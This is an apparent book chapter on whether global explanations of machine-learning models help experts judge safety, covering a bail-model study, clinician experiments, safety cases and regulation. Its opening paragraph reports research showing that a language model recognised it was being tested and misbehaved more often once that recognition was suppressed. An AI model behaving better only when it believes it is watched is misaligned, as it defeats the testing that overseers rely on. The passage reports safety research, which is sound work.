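Developers of large language models have used similar tests before release. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a safety testing report published with the model in September 2025, describes one example. The model often recognised that it was being tested, so its good behaviour might not continue in ordinary use. Researchers looked for internal representations linked to this recognition, suppressed them and repeated some of the tests. Misbehaviour became more common in some cases, which suggests that the recognition had been improving the results. Anthropic included this evidence in its assessment of the model's behaviour, but based its formal decision about the required level of safeguards mainly on tests of dangerous capabilities. The method resembles cutting the tag out of a horse photograph, except that the researchers removed something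 inside the model. Suppressing a representation may also disturb whatever else the model uses it for, a weakness shared by other removal tests.

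## What do domain experts conclude from a global explanation?

The auditors of the horse and COVID-19 classifiers could edit images and retrain networks. An expert who has to approve a model may have only a global explanation, some test results and her own knowledge of the task. Researchers have studied what people conclude in that position, but their studies are hard to compare because they record different outcomes. If a radiologist reads a global explanation of the knee network, a researcher could record any of these:

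1. Satisfaction: does she find the explanation clear and useful?
2. Trust: would she rely on the network, or recommend deploying it?
3. Prediction: can she tell what grade the network will give a new radiograph?
4. Correct judgement: does she accept the network if it is sound and reject it if it is faulty?

Assurance depends on experts judging the model correctly, but a misleading explanation can increase both their satisfaction and their trust. A radiologist's ability to predict the network's grades is a better sign that she understands it, but she might predict well simply by grading each radiograph herself. If the network agrees with radiologists on 90 per cent of images, she would be right about roughly 90 per cent of its grades without reading the explanation, so the test needs plenty of images that the network gets wrong. To measure correct judgement, researchers also need a sound model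 as well as a faulty one, because someone who rejects every model will also reject the faulty one.

### Law students and a bail model

In the United States, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether to release the defendant on bail until the trial. Lakkaraju and Bastani used records of about 32,000 released defendants, each described by 37 features, to study how explanations affect trust in a model that predicts who will flee or commit another crime. Of the 47 law students they recruited, 16 said they knew bail decisions in depth and 31 had some familiarity with them. The students first marked which features a model should use or leave out. They most often excluded race and gender, and most often included earlier jail terms and earlier failures to appear in court.

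The researchers then built a model that did the opposite, using race and gender and ignoring both of the most wanted features. It was right for 83 per cent of the defendants in the test data. They produced three rule sets to explain it. Each of 41 students saw either the model itself or one of the rule sets, chosen at random, and was asked to say yes or no to whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

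| What the students saw | Race and gender | Jail terms and missed court dates | Fidelity (%) | Would deploy the model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Included | Left out | 100 | 9.1 |
| Rule set with both kinds of feature | Included | Included | 98.9 | 10 |
| Rule set with neither | Left out | Left out | 97.3 | 70 |
| Rule set with only the desired features | Left out | Included | 98.2 | 88 |

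All the students judged the same model. Most of those who saw race and gender in the rules rejected it, while most of the others accepted it. Lakkaraju and Bastani had proved that misleading explanations like this can have high fidelity, and in this study people with relevant knowledge believed them.

The students' reasoning was sensible if the rules described the model, but they wrongly assumed that the model didn't use any feature missing from the rules. The researchers had told them beforehand that the explanations were correlational and not causal. This warning probably didn't help, because a student could accept that the rules don't show what causes people to flee and still believe that the rules list every feature the model uses.

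The study is better evidence about the effect of prohibited features, here race and gender, than about the effect of desired ones. Among students shown rules with the desired features, 10 per cent would deploy the model when the rules also mentioned race and gender, and 88 per cent when they did not. The students' written reasons also mostly concerned race and gender. When the rules left out race and gender, adding the desired features raised the share only from 70 to 88 per cent. The paper does not report group sizes, but the percentages fit 1 student in 11, 1 in 10, 7 in 10 and 8 in 9, which accounts for 40 of the 41 students. If one more student in the last group had said no, its share would have been 78 per cent, so the gap between 70 and 88 per cent could easily be chance.

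The small groups also make the size of the effect much less certain than its direction. Lakkaraju and Bastani's headline figure is that students were 9.8 times as likely to trust the model after seeing the most misleading rule set as after seeing the model itself. Only one person in the group that saw the model trusted it. If two had, the ratio would have been about 4.9.

The participants were students, and practising judges or defence lawyers might have been more suspicious. The yes-or-no answers also don't show how confident each person was or whether they would have asked for more evidence. Most importantly for assurance, the experiment did not include a sound model, so although it shows that an explanation can lead people to accept a faulty model, it does not show how often the same people would wrongly reject a good one.

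The remaining six students could explore the model interactively. They could ask, for example, how the model treats defendants of different races, and the software would produce rules that separate defendants by race. Only one of the six trusted the model. This is encouraging, but with six people, the true share who would trust it could be from under 1 per cent to about 64 per cent. The students had also already named race and gender as features to avoid, so they knew what to ask about. A radiologist who has never thought of the hospital tag would not know to ask about it.

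### Misreading and anchoring

People who build models also misread explanations of them. Researchers who observed 11 data scientists and surveyed 197 found that they over-trusted and misused two common tools, one for additive models and one for SHAP. Few could accurately describe what the tools' charts showed. Kaur (2024) cites several studies in which practitioners and lay users could not judge the data and the model accurately even with such tools. Researchers had hoped that tools like these would improve people's judgment. In *Gamut*, Hohman, Head and colleagues (2019) built an interactive display to study how data scientists understand models. They were concerned that data scientists without good tools would act on hidden biases and spurious correlations.

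People can therefore misread the curves of even an additive model, which needs no separate explanation. An expert who reads a curve correctly may still invent a reason for its shape, just as the physicians in the heartbeat study justified wrong predictions.

Experts may also anchor on the first interpretation they see. In *DECODE* (2026), experts judged automatically generated explanations of a model's features with no ground truth to check them against. All of them relied mainly on groups of explanations that agreed with one another. When a feature was ambiguous, this agreement changed their first guesses about what it meant. These changes may have corrected some errors, but *DECODE* warns that people who consult the agreed view before forming their own can become anchored to it. Here too, a radiologist should write down her own interpretation of a discovered concept before she sees its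 label.

*DECODE* also found that combining several experts' judgements gave better labels than any one expert did. Majority voting helps when experts make different mistakes. It would not have helped with the bail model, because most of the students who saw a rule set without race and gender made the same mistake. Similarly, a panel of radiologists who all expect joint-space narrowing could unanimously accept a misleading ranking.

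### When lower trust is the right result

Some explanations do make people more suspicious of a bad model. In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025) ran experiments with 818 people who were not machine learning experts. The participants saw local explanations of loan-approval models, some of which were biased. To measure comprehension, the researchers asked what the model would decide for a given person, which feature mattered most and which factors pushed the decision each way. They asked separately how much participants trusted the model and whether they thought it was biased.

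People who understood a biased model better trusted it less, largely because they noticed the bias. The researchers then varied the display's design to test whether it caused these changes. Stating the feature values explicitly helped people detect bias slightly (0.22 standard deviations). A developer who measured only trust would have concluded that the clearer display was worse.

Trust also rose by 0.44 standard deviations when the researchers made the model fairer, and by 0.19 when they changed only the display so that people perceived less bias. Higher trust after a redesign could therefore mean that the model has improved or that its faults have become harder to see. These experiments used local explanations and non-experts, so the effect sizes may not carry over to a radiologist using a global ranking, but the problem with using trust as the measure still applies.

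### Experiments with practising clinicians

Most of the evidence about clinicians concerns whether they accept a model's advice about one patient. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies, each with at least 30 health professionals. Thirteen compared performance with and without an explanation. Explanations improved performance in five, made no difference in six and worsened it in two. Trust and related attitudes increased in four studies, decreased in three and were unaffected in three.

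The disagreement may arise partly because an explanation can make any advice more persuasive. In two of the studies, explanations led clinicians to accept more correct advice, and in three they made clinicians more likely to err when the model was wrong. Suppose that a model is right about 90 patients in 100, and that an explanation raises doctors' acceptance of correct advice from 80 to 90 per cent and of incorrect advice from 40 to 60 per cent. The doctors would accept nine more correct recommendations and two more incorrect ones. Their average performance would probably improve, but they would catch four of the model's ten errors instead of six.

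Jackson and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers aim for "appropriate trust", in which clinicians accept a model's advice only when trust is warranted. Few studies are designed to show whether clinicians do this. Only five of the 45 studies measured clinicians' attitudes, actions and performance together, and only two took place in real clinical settings.

The review also reports that local explanations worked better than global ones, with better performance in one study and more agreement with the model's advice in another. However, Jackson and colleagues define a global explanation as information about a model's architecture and overall performance, so the comparison shows little about rule sets or rankings of cues. It also concerns decisions about single patients, where a local explanation is the natural choice, rather than decisions about whether to deploy a model.

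#### Better decisions with explanations

Two recent studies found that clinicians did better with a model and its explanations than without them. In *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool*, 20 physicians each assessed ten real patients with lung cancer, first without the model and then with its predictions and SHAP explanations. On one task, predicting whether treatment would control the disease, accuracy rose from 57 to 65 per cent and sensitivity from 72 to 87 per cent, while specificity fell slightly. Both lung cancer specialists and other doctors improved. But the physicians saw the predictions and explanations together, so the predictions alone might have produced the whole improvement.

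*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) separated the two. Eight clinicians chose insulin doses for 40 hospital patients in three rounds, at least a week apart. A panel of three specialists set the reference doses.

| What the clinicians had | Average error (units of insulin) | Average confidence (1 to 10) |
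|---|---|---|
| Patient records only | 1.14 | 7.18 |
| Records and the model's recommended dose | 1.01 | 7.79 |
| Records, recommended dose and explanation | 0.89 | 8.49 |

Clinicians with explanations were significantly more accurate than clinicians without help from the model. Adding the explanation reduced their error from 1.01 to 0.89, but this change was not statistically significant. Some of it could come from practice, because the clinicians were seeing the same patients for the third time. Explanations may still help, especially less experienced doctors, whose accuracy improved most. But clinicians' confidence kept rising even where the gain in accuracy was uncertain.

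The researchers also tested ten cases in which they shuffled the explanations without telling the clinicians. The benefit, measured by a score that combines accuracy and confidence, shrank and sometimes reversed, especially for junior doctors. The clinicians were paying attention to the content of the explanations, but they did not reliably recognise and ignore nonsense.

#### Explanations adjusted to agree with experts

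The insulin study also illustrates a risk of using explanations to check a model, because the researchers made its explanations agree with medical knowledge without changing the network that recommends the doses. He et al. first computed explanations that contradicted medical knowledge in places. Working with three specialists, they then added constraints to the explanation method until its output agreed with that knowledge. The share of the specialists' chosen factors in the explanation's top ten rose from 58.6 to 80.6 per cent.

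In one case, a patient's insulin before lunch had dropped from 6 to 3 units the day before, and blood sugar after lunch had risen from 11.7 to 14.8 mmol/L. According to medical knowledge, this combination should not lower the next dose. The original explanation gave it a negative effect, and the constrained explanation gave it a positive one. If the original method had misrepresented the network, the constraint made a useful correction. But if the network did lower the dose, the constraint hid a dangerous fault from the doctors most likely to recognise it.

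The specialists judged the explanations against medical guidance, which measures plausibility. He et al. could have tested which explanation was faithful to the network by changing the insulin and blood sugar values together and recording how its recommendation changed. Lakkaraju and Bastani used a technique similar to He et al.'s to mislead people, rewarding their algorithm for including desired features and barring it from using prohibited ones. He et al. wanted to help doctors, but an expert's agreement with an explanation is not evidence about the model if the method guarantees that agreement.

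### Which outcomes have researchers measured for global explanations?

Much of the evidence concerns satisfaction or what experts say they want. Liu and colleagues reviewed 22 studies of health professionals, 17 of which were qualitative. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) describes software for editing the curves of an additive model. Seven data scientists tried it on a model that predicts whether people will repay loans, then completed a usability survey and an interview. Their answers can help improve the software but don't show whether its users would find a fault in a model.

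*MiMICRI* (Guo, Deng and colleagues, 2024) evaluated a more active way to test a model, in which experts replace parts of a patient's heart scan with the same parts from other patients' scans. High blood pressure thickens the muscle of the left ventricle, so a doctor can substitute a thinner muscle and see whether the predicted likelihood of high blood pressure falls. The two medical experts who tried it found it helpful for checking the model against medical facts and comparing groups of patients. They also worried that some recombined hearts were unrealistic, because the parts of a heart depend on one another. The study suggests that experts can use this kind of test, but two favourable opinions cannot establish how many faulty models it would expose.

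Trust is easy to measure, and researchers often measure nothing else. *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* (Brown, Oguss and colleagues, 2026) tested three types of local explanation with 39 nurses and physicians, using a model that predicts whether a patient will deteriorate. With all three types, participants reported trusting the model more and understanding it better. But the model had rated all five patients in the study as high risk, and an experienced clinician had confirmed that they looked high risk. Because the study included no wrong predictions, it can't show whether explanations would raise trust in those too.

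Fewer studies test whether people can predict a model's behaviour. Kaufman and colleagues cite a finding that only 22 per cent of explainability tools had user studies that measured comprehension. For global explanations, Lakkaraju and Bastani mention earlier experiments in which people found it harder to work out a model's output from longer explanations. Asking people whether they feel they understand a model, as Brown and colleagues did, is no substitute for testing their predictions, because the law students who saw the misleading rules might well have said they understood the bail model.

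Some evidence on judgement is favourable. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* includes a study in which global explanations increased trust and reduced over-trust. Both can happen if people rely on the model more when it is right and less when it is wrong.

Two experiments come closer to measuring whether people correctly accept or reject a whole model, but the bail study, whose participants had legal training, included no sound model, and the 200-person study of planted faults included one but did not test domain experts. A stronger experiment would give radiologists the test results of several networks, some sound and some faulty, and give half the radiologists a global explanation of each network as well. Suppose those without explanations rejected 30 per cent of the faulty networks and 10 per cent of the sound ones, and those with explanations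 rejected 50 and 30 per cent. The radiologists with explanations would have caught more faulty networks, but the gap between the two rejection rates would be 20 percentage points in both groups. That would suggest that the explanations had mainly made the radiologists more cautious.

### A checklist for evaluating explanations

*Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* (Brankovic, Cook and colleagues, 2025) proposes a common structure for evaluating explanations in medicine. The 14 items cover an explanation's purpose, its value to clinicians, its technical quality and what it reveals about the model. Clinicians rate domain relevance, coherence and actionability on separate four-point scales. Brankovic and colleagues recommend involving several experts and advise against combining the ratings into one score, because each scale measures something different.

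The checklist's technical items address several known weaknesses. Developers should report how much a global ranking changes when they resample the data or retrain the model from a different random start. They should check whether different explanation methods agree, and compare the main features behind correct predictions with those behind errors. The checklist also includes a reminder to treat explanations only as a supplement to clinical judgement.

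The items for correctness and coherence are less satisfactory. Coherence means plausibility, or agreement with background knowledge and expert beliefs. Correctness means agreement with a ground truth. For images, Brankovic and colleagues suggest measuring correctness by how well a heatmap matches a known region, and they suggest the same kind of measure for domain relevance. A heatmap that correctly showed a model relying on a hospital tag would score badly on both. A high score for correctness might therefore show only that the explanation highlights what doctors expect.

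The bail study is a useful test of the checklist, although it isn't medical. Experts would probably rate the rule set that lists only the desired features as relevant and coherent. The bias item includes checking whether features such as race have unusually high importance in a global explanation, but this rule set doesn't mention race. Two other recommendations might expose the fault. Comparing explanations would show that rule sets with nearly equal fidelity list different features. Brankovic and colleagues also suggest combining explanations with fairness measures, which compare a model's outputs and errors between groups directly and so don't depend on the rules being faithful.

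None of the 14 items covers whether clinicians accept sound models and reject faulty ones. A developer could complete the checklist with favourable ratings and still not know whether the explanation helps anyone notice a fault. Brankovic and colleagues describe the checklist as provisional and plan to revise it through a structured process for reaching expert agreement. They could usefully add an item for reporting the share of faulty models and the share of sound models that clinicians accept, with and without the explanation.

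## What can a global explanation contribute to a safety case?

In many industries, and in parts of healthcare, developers of safety-critical systems assemble a safety case, which Jia and colleagues define as an argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe to deploy in its context of use. A global explanation can be part of that evidence, so the experts who approve the system rarely have to decide from an explanation alone. The explanation's value depends on which claim it supports and how much of that claim it covers.

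### How a safety case divides a claim

A safety case starts from a top claim that is too broad to test directly, such as "this system is safe to use on this ward". The developer keeps dividing it into narrower claims until a test result, an analysis or a document can support each one. Many developers draw the argument as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation, which puts claims in rectangles and evidence in circles, and marks unfinished branches with a diamond. A reviewer can then check whether the narrower claims, if true, would establish the claim above them, and whether each piece of evidence is strong enough for its claim.

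Jia and colleagues drew part of such a tree for a neural network that helps intensive-care staff decide when to take a patient off a ventilator. Removing the breathing tube too early may force staff to reinsert it urgently, while removing it too late prolongs the patient's risk of complications such as pneumonia. The network uses 25 features to predict whether a patient will be ready for extubation (removal of the tube) in the next hour. The tree's top claim is that the network meets the safety requirement "prediction of readiness for extubation is timely".

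| Claim | Evidence | State of the branch |
|---|---|---|
| The data are complete, accurate, balanced and relevant | Outside the scope of the case study | Unfinished |
| The choice of algorithm weighs performance against explainability | Comparison of six kinds of model | Complete |
| Training reflects the safety requirement | Analysis of influential training cases | Partly complete |
| The software is correctly built | Outside the scope of the case study | Unfinished |
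| The network performs well | Area under the curve of 0.923 | Complete |
| The network is robust | Altered versions of one patient's record | Needs more patients |
| The clinical association is valid | Feature ranking, compared with clinical evidence | Complete |

The requirement doesn't define how early is too early or how often the network may be wrong, so a reviewer can't tell what evidence would satisfy it. The performance branch also sets no safety target and only compares the network with other models. The network's area under the curve was 0.923, compared with 0.827 for logistic regression, 0.808 for a decision tree and 0.748 for a random forest. These scores justify choosing the network over models that clinicians could read. A value of 0.923 means that, given one random "ready" case and one random "not ready" case, the network scores the "not ready" case higher about 8 per cent of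 the time. This value doesn't show how many patients would have the tube removed too early, because that depends on the score at which staff act.

The training branch rests on an explanation by example. Jia and colleagues trained one network with, and one without, patients whose extubation had failed, meaning that the breathing tube had to go back in within 48 hours. They picked a test case on which the two networks disagreed and estimated how much each training case had helped or harmed the prediction. Three of the 15 most harmful cases were failed extubations, so they left this group out of the training data. That makes sense if the network learned from the records that these patients had been ready for extubation. But failed extubations are the harm that the system should prevent, and a network that never trains on them may not learn to recognise such patients. A reviewer would want to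 see separate results for this group.

### Testing the claim of a valid clinical association

The global explanation supports the claim about clinical association. Jia and colleagues produced it with DeepLIFT, which compares the network's response to a patient with its response to a chosen reference input and divides the difference among the features. They then averaged each feature's scores over the whole data set. The five highest-scoring features were the patient's level of sedation, the share of oxygen in the inhaled air, the ventilator's mode, and two airway pressures. Ethnicity, gender and age scored near zero. The researchers compared the ranking with a published checklist for weaning patients off ventilators and consulted clinicians, who can judge a list of features even though they can't interpret the network.

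The ranking is reasonable evidence that, on these records, the network does not depend mainly on an absurd feature. If the type of admission had ranked first, the developers would have had to find out why. But the safety case uses the ranking to support a much stronger claim, and that inference has several weak points.

#### The ranking and the claim concern different relationships

Jia and colleagues define clinical association as an evidence-backed link between the system's output and the patient's condition in the system's intended population. The ranking, however, concerns the link between the inputs and the output. A network could use all the right inputs and still combine them into a score that is a poor guide to readiness, just as the dosing model added weight and kidney function instead of multiplying them. The performance test is more direct evidence of clinical association because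 it compares outputs with patients' outcomes.

#### Some expected cues record what staff had already decided

Clinicians control the ventilator's mode directly, and may change it and reduce sedation because they have already judged that a patient is nearly ready to come off the ventilator. A network that relies on these changes would score well on past records, and its ranking of features would match the checklist because staff follow the checklist. It would be less useful, though, to a doctor who hasn't yet decided whether the patient is ready. Jia and colleagues don't examine this possibility, but a developer could do so by testing the network on records from before staff began to prepare the patient.

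#### Averages hide direction and interactions

McDermid and colleagues show a chart of signed scores for the same task, and they interpret a score near zero as little importance. But positive and negative scores can cancel out, like the curves in the toy model, so the near-zero bar for age doesn't prove that age is irrelevant. The ranking also doesn't show whether the network treats high airway pressure differently in a sedated patient and an alert one.

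McDermid and colleagues also warn that it is over-simplistic to call a network less biased because gender and age score near zero, since ignoring protected characteristics rarely removes the risk of bias. They think the chart helps regulators ask the right questions.

#### The reference input can change the order

Jia and colleagues used the lowest value of every feature in the data as the reference. This makes the reference an imaginary patient with the lowest recorded heart rate, lowest blood pressure and deepest sedation, who probably resembles nobody in the data.

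A linear model shows how much the choice of reference value matters. Each feature's score is $w_i(x_i - r_i)$, where $w_i$ is the feature's weight, $x_i$ its value and $r_i$ its reference value. Suppose, with invented weights, that the readiness score rises by 0.1 for each point on a sedation scale (−5 is unrousable, 0 is alert and calm) and falls by 0.01 for each percentage point of inhaled oxygen. The average patient is at −1 on the scale and needs 45 per cent oxygen.

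| Reference | Average score for sedation | Average score for oxygen | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest values (−5, 21%) | +0.40 | −0.24 | Sedation |
| Alert patient breathing ordinary air (0, 21%) | −0.10 | −0.24 | Oxygen |
| Average patient (−1, 45%) | 0 | 0 | Neither |

The model is the same in every row, but a clinician who saw only the top row would conclude that sedation matters most, and one who saw only the second would conclude the opposite. Jia and colleagues explain why they chose DeepLIFT, but they don't report whether the ranking changes with a different reference. A reviewer should ask for the ranking under at least one other reference.

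#### The match with clinical evidence is partial

Jia and colleagues start with the feature ranking and look for matches in the checklist. They connect the top features to the checklist's first and third entries, and give a clinical explanation for the ventilator mode. They don't mention the second entry or show that every checklist item ranks highly. The match would be stronger evidence if the clinicians had written down their expected order before they saw the ranking.

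The records also come from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care patients at one hospital in Boston. Another hospital may use other ventilator modes or reduce sedation at a different stage, and the ranking can't show how the network would respond there.

### Robustness shown for one patient

The robustness branch uses counterfactual examples, which are altered versions of a patient's record that change the prediction. For one patient, a 78-year-old woman, the network's score was 0.93, strongly in favour of continued ventilation. Software found three altered records that brought the score below 0.5, where the prediction switches to removing the tube. Two of them changed five features and the third changed nine. Jia and colleagues conclude that at least five features have to change, which shows robustness for this patient, but they say that one patient is not enough to show that the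 network is robust.

Even for this patient, the evidence is weaker than it looks, because the search shows that five changes are sufficient but doesn't rule out a combination of three or four that the software missed. All three altered records also include a new ventilator mode, a lower airway pressure and a successfully completed breathing trial. Staff take these steps when they wean a patient, which adds to the suspicion that the network's output partly reflects their decisions.

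The number of features that must change to reverse a prediction is also an ambiguous measure of safety. A prediction that reverses after one trivial change is fragile, but some single changes should reverse it. If a patient's oxygen saturation collapsed, a safe system would stop recommending removal of the tube regardless of the other 24 features.

Jia and colleagues concede that their evidence is not sufficient to justify using the network in a clinic, and that clinical trials will often be necessary. They add that demonstrating a valid clinical association does not necessarily lead to trust, that there is no agreed way to evaluate explanation methods, and that published comparisons of the same methods have produced different results. They conclude that explanations are valuable in assuring safety but insufficient by themselves.

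They also use a six-sided diagram to show how explainability relates to safety as a whole. Its axes are performance, robustness, explainability, data management, the human-machine interface and other safety controls, and the area enclosed by a system's scores gives a rough impression of its safety. They call the diagram a heuristic, and it should remain one, because the area depends on the order of the axes. A system that scores 1 on three neighbouring axes and 0 on the others covers a third of the hexagon, but if the same scores fall on alternate axes, the area is zero. The diagram is a useful reminder of what to consider, but it can't show how much a good explanation compensates for a weakness elsewhere.

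### What a failure rate requires

A reviewer deciding on deployment usually wants to know how often the system will fail. Tests can put a limit on that rate. Let $p$ be the true chance of failure on one case. The chance of seeing no failure in $n$ independent cases is $(1-p)^n$, and the 95 per cent upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance drops to 5 per cent:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad \Rightarrow \quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

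With 3,000 failure-free cases, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1 in 1,000, because at any higher rate the chance of seeing no failures would be less than 5 per cent. A single failure in the 3,000 raises the bound to about 1 in 630.

McDermid and colleagues evaluated their ventilator networks on 231 patient admissions. Even if a network had made no dangerous errors, and each admission counted as one independent case, the 95% upper confidence bound on its rate of dangerous errors would be about 1 in 78 admissions.

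The calculation assumes that the cases are independent and that they represent the patients, equipment and staff the system will be used with. Hourly predictions for one patient are not independent. Suppose that 3,000 predictions came from 231 patients, 13 each, and that errors for the same patient had a correlation of 0.5. After a standard correction, they would count as about 430 independent cases, and the bound would be roughly 1 in 140. Representativeness matters too, because 3,000 knee images from hospitals that tag their arthritic patients are very little evidence of how the system would perform at a clinic that doesn't tag them.

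A feature ranking gives no such bound, because it doesn't measure outcomes. For example, sedation might have a score of 0.500 for every patient in one network, while a second network is identical except that it reverses its answer for a random 1 patient in 200. The second network is wrong about 1 in 200 of the patients the first gets right, but its average score for sedation is 0.495, a difference too small to notice on a bar chart. If the chart averages absolute scores, it doesn't change at all.

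Testing also cannot practically show that failures are extremely rare. Aviation authorities conventionally expect failures that could destroy a large aircraft to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. Demonstrating that rate by testing alone would take three billion failure-free hours, or more than 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft. Engineers of conventional systems therefore also rely on knowledge of how the system works, such as which parts are redundant and how requirements trace to the code. An accurate account of a network's reasoning might one day contribute in the same way, but a ranking of average importance provides far less of this knowledge than a traced requirement does.

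### Rare events, new conditions and updates

Even a large test can provide almost no evidence about a model's reliability for a rare group. If a condition affects 1 patient in 1,000, a sample of 3,000 will contain about three such patients. If the model is right about all three, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on its failure rate for that condition is still 63 per cent. A global ranking of cues by average importance can also miss the group, because if a cue matters only for those patients, its importance for them is divided by 1,000 in the average.

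Military Aerospace's *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* describes how certification deals with this problem. Engineers deliberately examine equipment failures, invalid inputs and degraded sensors rather than waiting for them to appear in a sample. With a learned model, they also have to establish its limits and find situations where its confidence drops. A global explanation can help them choose which situations to test. If the ventilator network relies heavily on the ventilator's mode, the testers should include patients with unusual modes, missing entries and modes that staff have recorded wrongly. The safety case then includes the test results as evidence and the ranking as the reason for choosing those tests.

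Conditions of use also change. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (Borra, Dey and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 5,478 prostate scans from 13 European centres. When researchers trained models on scans from one manufacturer or protocol and tested them on another, the area under the curve fell by 0.05 on average. A ranking computed on the original scans would not have predicted the size of that loss, though it might have raised the suspicion of a loss if it included a cue that depends on the scanner.

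Developers can monitor the explanations after deployment to look for such changes, but the explanations can also shift when the model is working properly. Lago and colleagues applied two heatmap methods to a network that finds lesions, using 150 synthetic mammograms, then varied the radiation dose and rotated the images. The heatmaps shifted noticeably while the network's accuracy stayed stable. To avoid false alarms, a hospital would first have to measure how much the explanations vary when nothing is wrong.

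Model updates affect every branch of the tree. Jia and colleagues say developers should generate explanations again whenever they update the model. The heart-rhythm study shows why, since some concepts changed direction between copies of a network. The failure-rate bound was also established only for the version that produced the 3,000 clean results, so a developer who wants to reuse it has to argue that the update could not have introduced new failures.

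### What laws and guidance ask for

The European Union's AI Act contains the most explicit legal duties. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*, an amending regulation that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as employment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, and until 2 August 2028 for safety components of products that EU product law already covers. The full requirements apply directly to medical devices, but the Act works mainly through aviation law for civil aviation. Systems in service before these dates fall under the duties only if their design changes significantly, although the position of public authorities is less clear.

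Article 13 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk systems to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output". Article 14 requires human oversight by people who can interpret the output correctly, taking into account the "interpretation tools and methods available". Both articles treat explanation as help for the people who use a system, not as proof that the system is safe. Article 9 covers testing and calls for "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", and a feature ranking doesn't show whether a system meets such a threshold. A hospital could therefore use a global explanation to meet some of its transparency duties, but it would still need test results.

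The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised many devices that nobody can explain in detail. *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, a 2021 article in *Science*, notes that a substantial proportion of the AI devices the FDA had cleared or approved use black-box models such as deep learning. In 2024 the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published transparency principles for such devices. The regulators ask manufacturers to communicate a device's intended use, development, performance and, "when available, logic", so they encourage an account of the model's reasoning but do not require one.

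The claim of a valid clinical association also comes from regulators, in guidance on clinical evaluation that an international forum of device regulators wrote and the FDA issued in 2017. Using a feature ranking to support that claim is Jia and colleagues' own proposal. In their own research, Lago and colleagues at the FDA observe a "lack of evaluation techniques for assessing the quality of provided explanations" and propose scoring explanations on consistency, plausibility, fidelity and usefulness. Until regulators agree on such tests, they have little basis for deciding how much an explanation should count.

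European aviation rules for trustworthy AI are still in draft. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed detailed specifications on 10 November 2025 (Czech Civil Aviation Authority, *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07*, 2025) and expects them to maintain the current level of safety. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that public comments had closed in March, that the agency had not yet published its responses, and that a second proposal would apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

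The agency's technical guidance is further along. EASA's announcement of the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning lists "learning assurance", "AI explainability" and "ethics-based assessment" as separate foundation concepts. Learning assurance covers the evidence that developers have trained and tested a model properly. EASA opened a third issue for consultation in June 2026, which extends the guidance to further techniques, including reinforcement learning. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* also lists explainability alongside technical robustness, the mitigation of safety risks and human oversight in the proposed rules. An applicant would have to provide both explanations and evidence of robustness, and could not substitute one for the other.

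None of these provisions accepts an explanation as sufficient evidence of safety. The clearest support for using one as partial evidence comes from safety engineers. *Interpretability requirements*, Ward's guidance to developers for the University of York's programme on assuring autonomous systems, calls interpretability "one way in which we can provide assurance". Ward expects that developers will mainly need global explanations, to find a model's weaknesses, and that end users will need local ones.

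### Can validation do without explanations?

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (2021) that current explanation methods are unlikely to bring trust, transparency or less bias to decisions about individual patients. They recommend rigorous validation instead, on data from inside and outside the developer's institution, as a more direct route to these goals, and they caution against requiring explanations for clinical models. Doctors already rely on such evidence when they prescribe drugs that trials have shown to work but whose mechanism nobody fully understands. *Beware explanations from AI in health care* also opposes requiring explanations, because for black-box models this would mean relying on post hoc ones.

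Ghassemi and colleagues object that explanations describe what a model does but don't justify it. Jia and colleagues accept this, but reply that clinicians supply the justification when they compare the description with what they know. This reply holds only if the description is faithful and the clinicians judge it well. Neither condition can be taken for granted, since the law students accepted a biased bail model on the basis of a misleading rule set.

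McDermid and colleagues doubt that assurance for machine learning will ever be as rigorous as the standards for conventional software, and they expect explainability to fill part of the gap. They argue that when a machine takes over a decision from a person, showing how it decides is one way to gain confidence in the transfer. *Re-focusing explainability in medicine* (2022) proposes minimum standards for explanations that depend on the risks of each clinical situation, so that explanations are sufficient for doctors and patients without being exhaustive.

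The two camps disagree less than their titles suggest. Ghassemi and colleagues criticize the use of explanations in decisions about individual patients, whereas a safety case uses global explanations before deployment. Jia and colleagues never propose skipping validation. The two camps still disagree about whether explanations add anything once the validation is good.

In the earlier illustration, the reassuring picture of the knee network raised the radiologist's confidence from 80 to 84 per cent. Suppose that sound networks fail on 1 case in 10,000 and flawed ones on 1 in 100. A test of 300 cases without a failure would then raise her confidence from 80 to almost 99 per cent. As evidence, the picture is equivalent to about 31 test cases without a failure, and passing the stricter check, which only 20 per cent of flawed models do, is equivalent to about 157. On these numbers the advocates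 of validation are right, because a few hundred more test cases would make the explanation nearly redundant.

The comparison changes if the flaw doesn't show up in the test. If every test image comes from a hospital where the tag still predicts arthritis, the flawed network fails no more often than the sound one. Even 300,000 cases without a failure would then add no more to her confidence than 300 would, which is nothing, and even a weak explanation would give her more evidence. The asthma fault in the pneumonia model is a real example of such a flaw.

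As advocates of validation can argue, a more rigorous test, such as a trial in which doctors acted on the model's advice, would probably have exposed the fault. But it would have been exposed only after doctors sent patients with asthma home. Finding the fault beforehand spares those patients, which is a strong reason to examine a model before a trial, even if the trial's results determine whether to deploy it.

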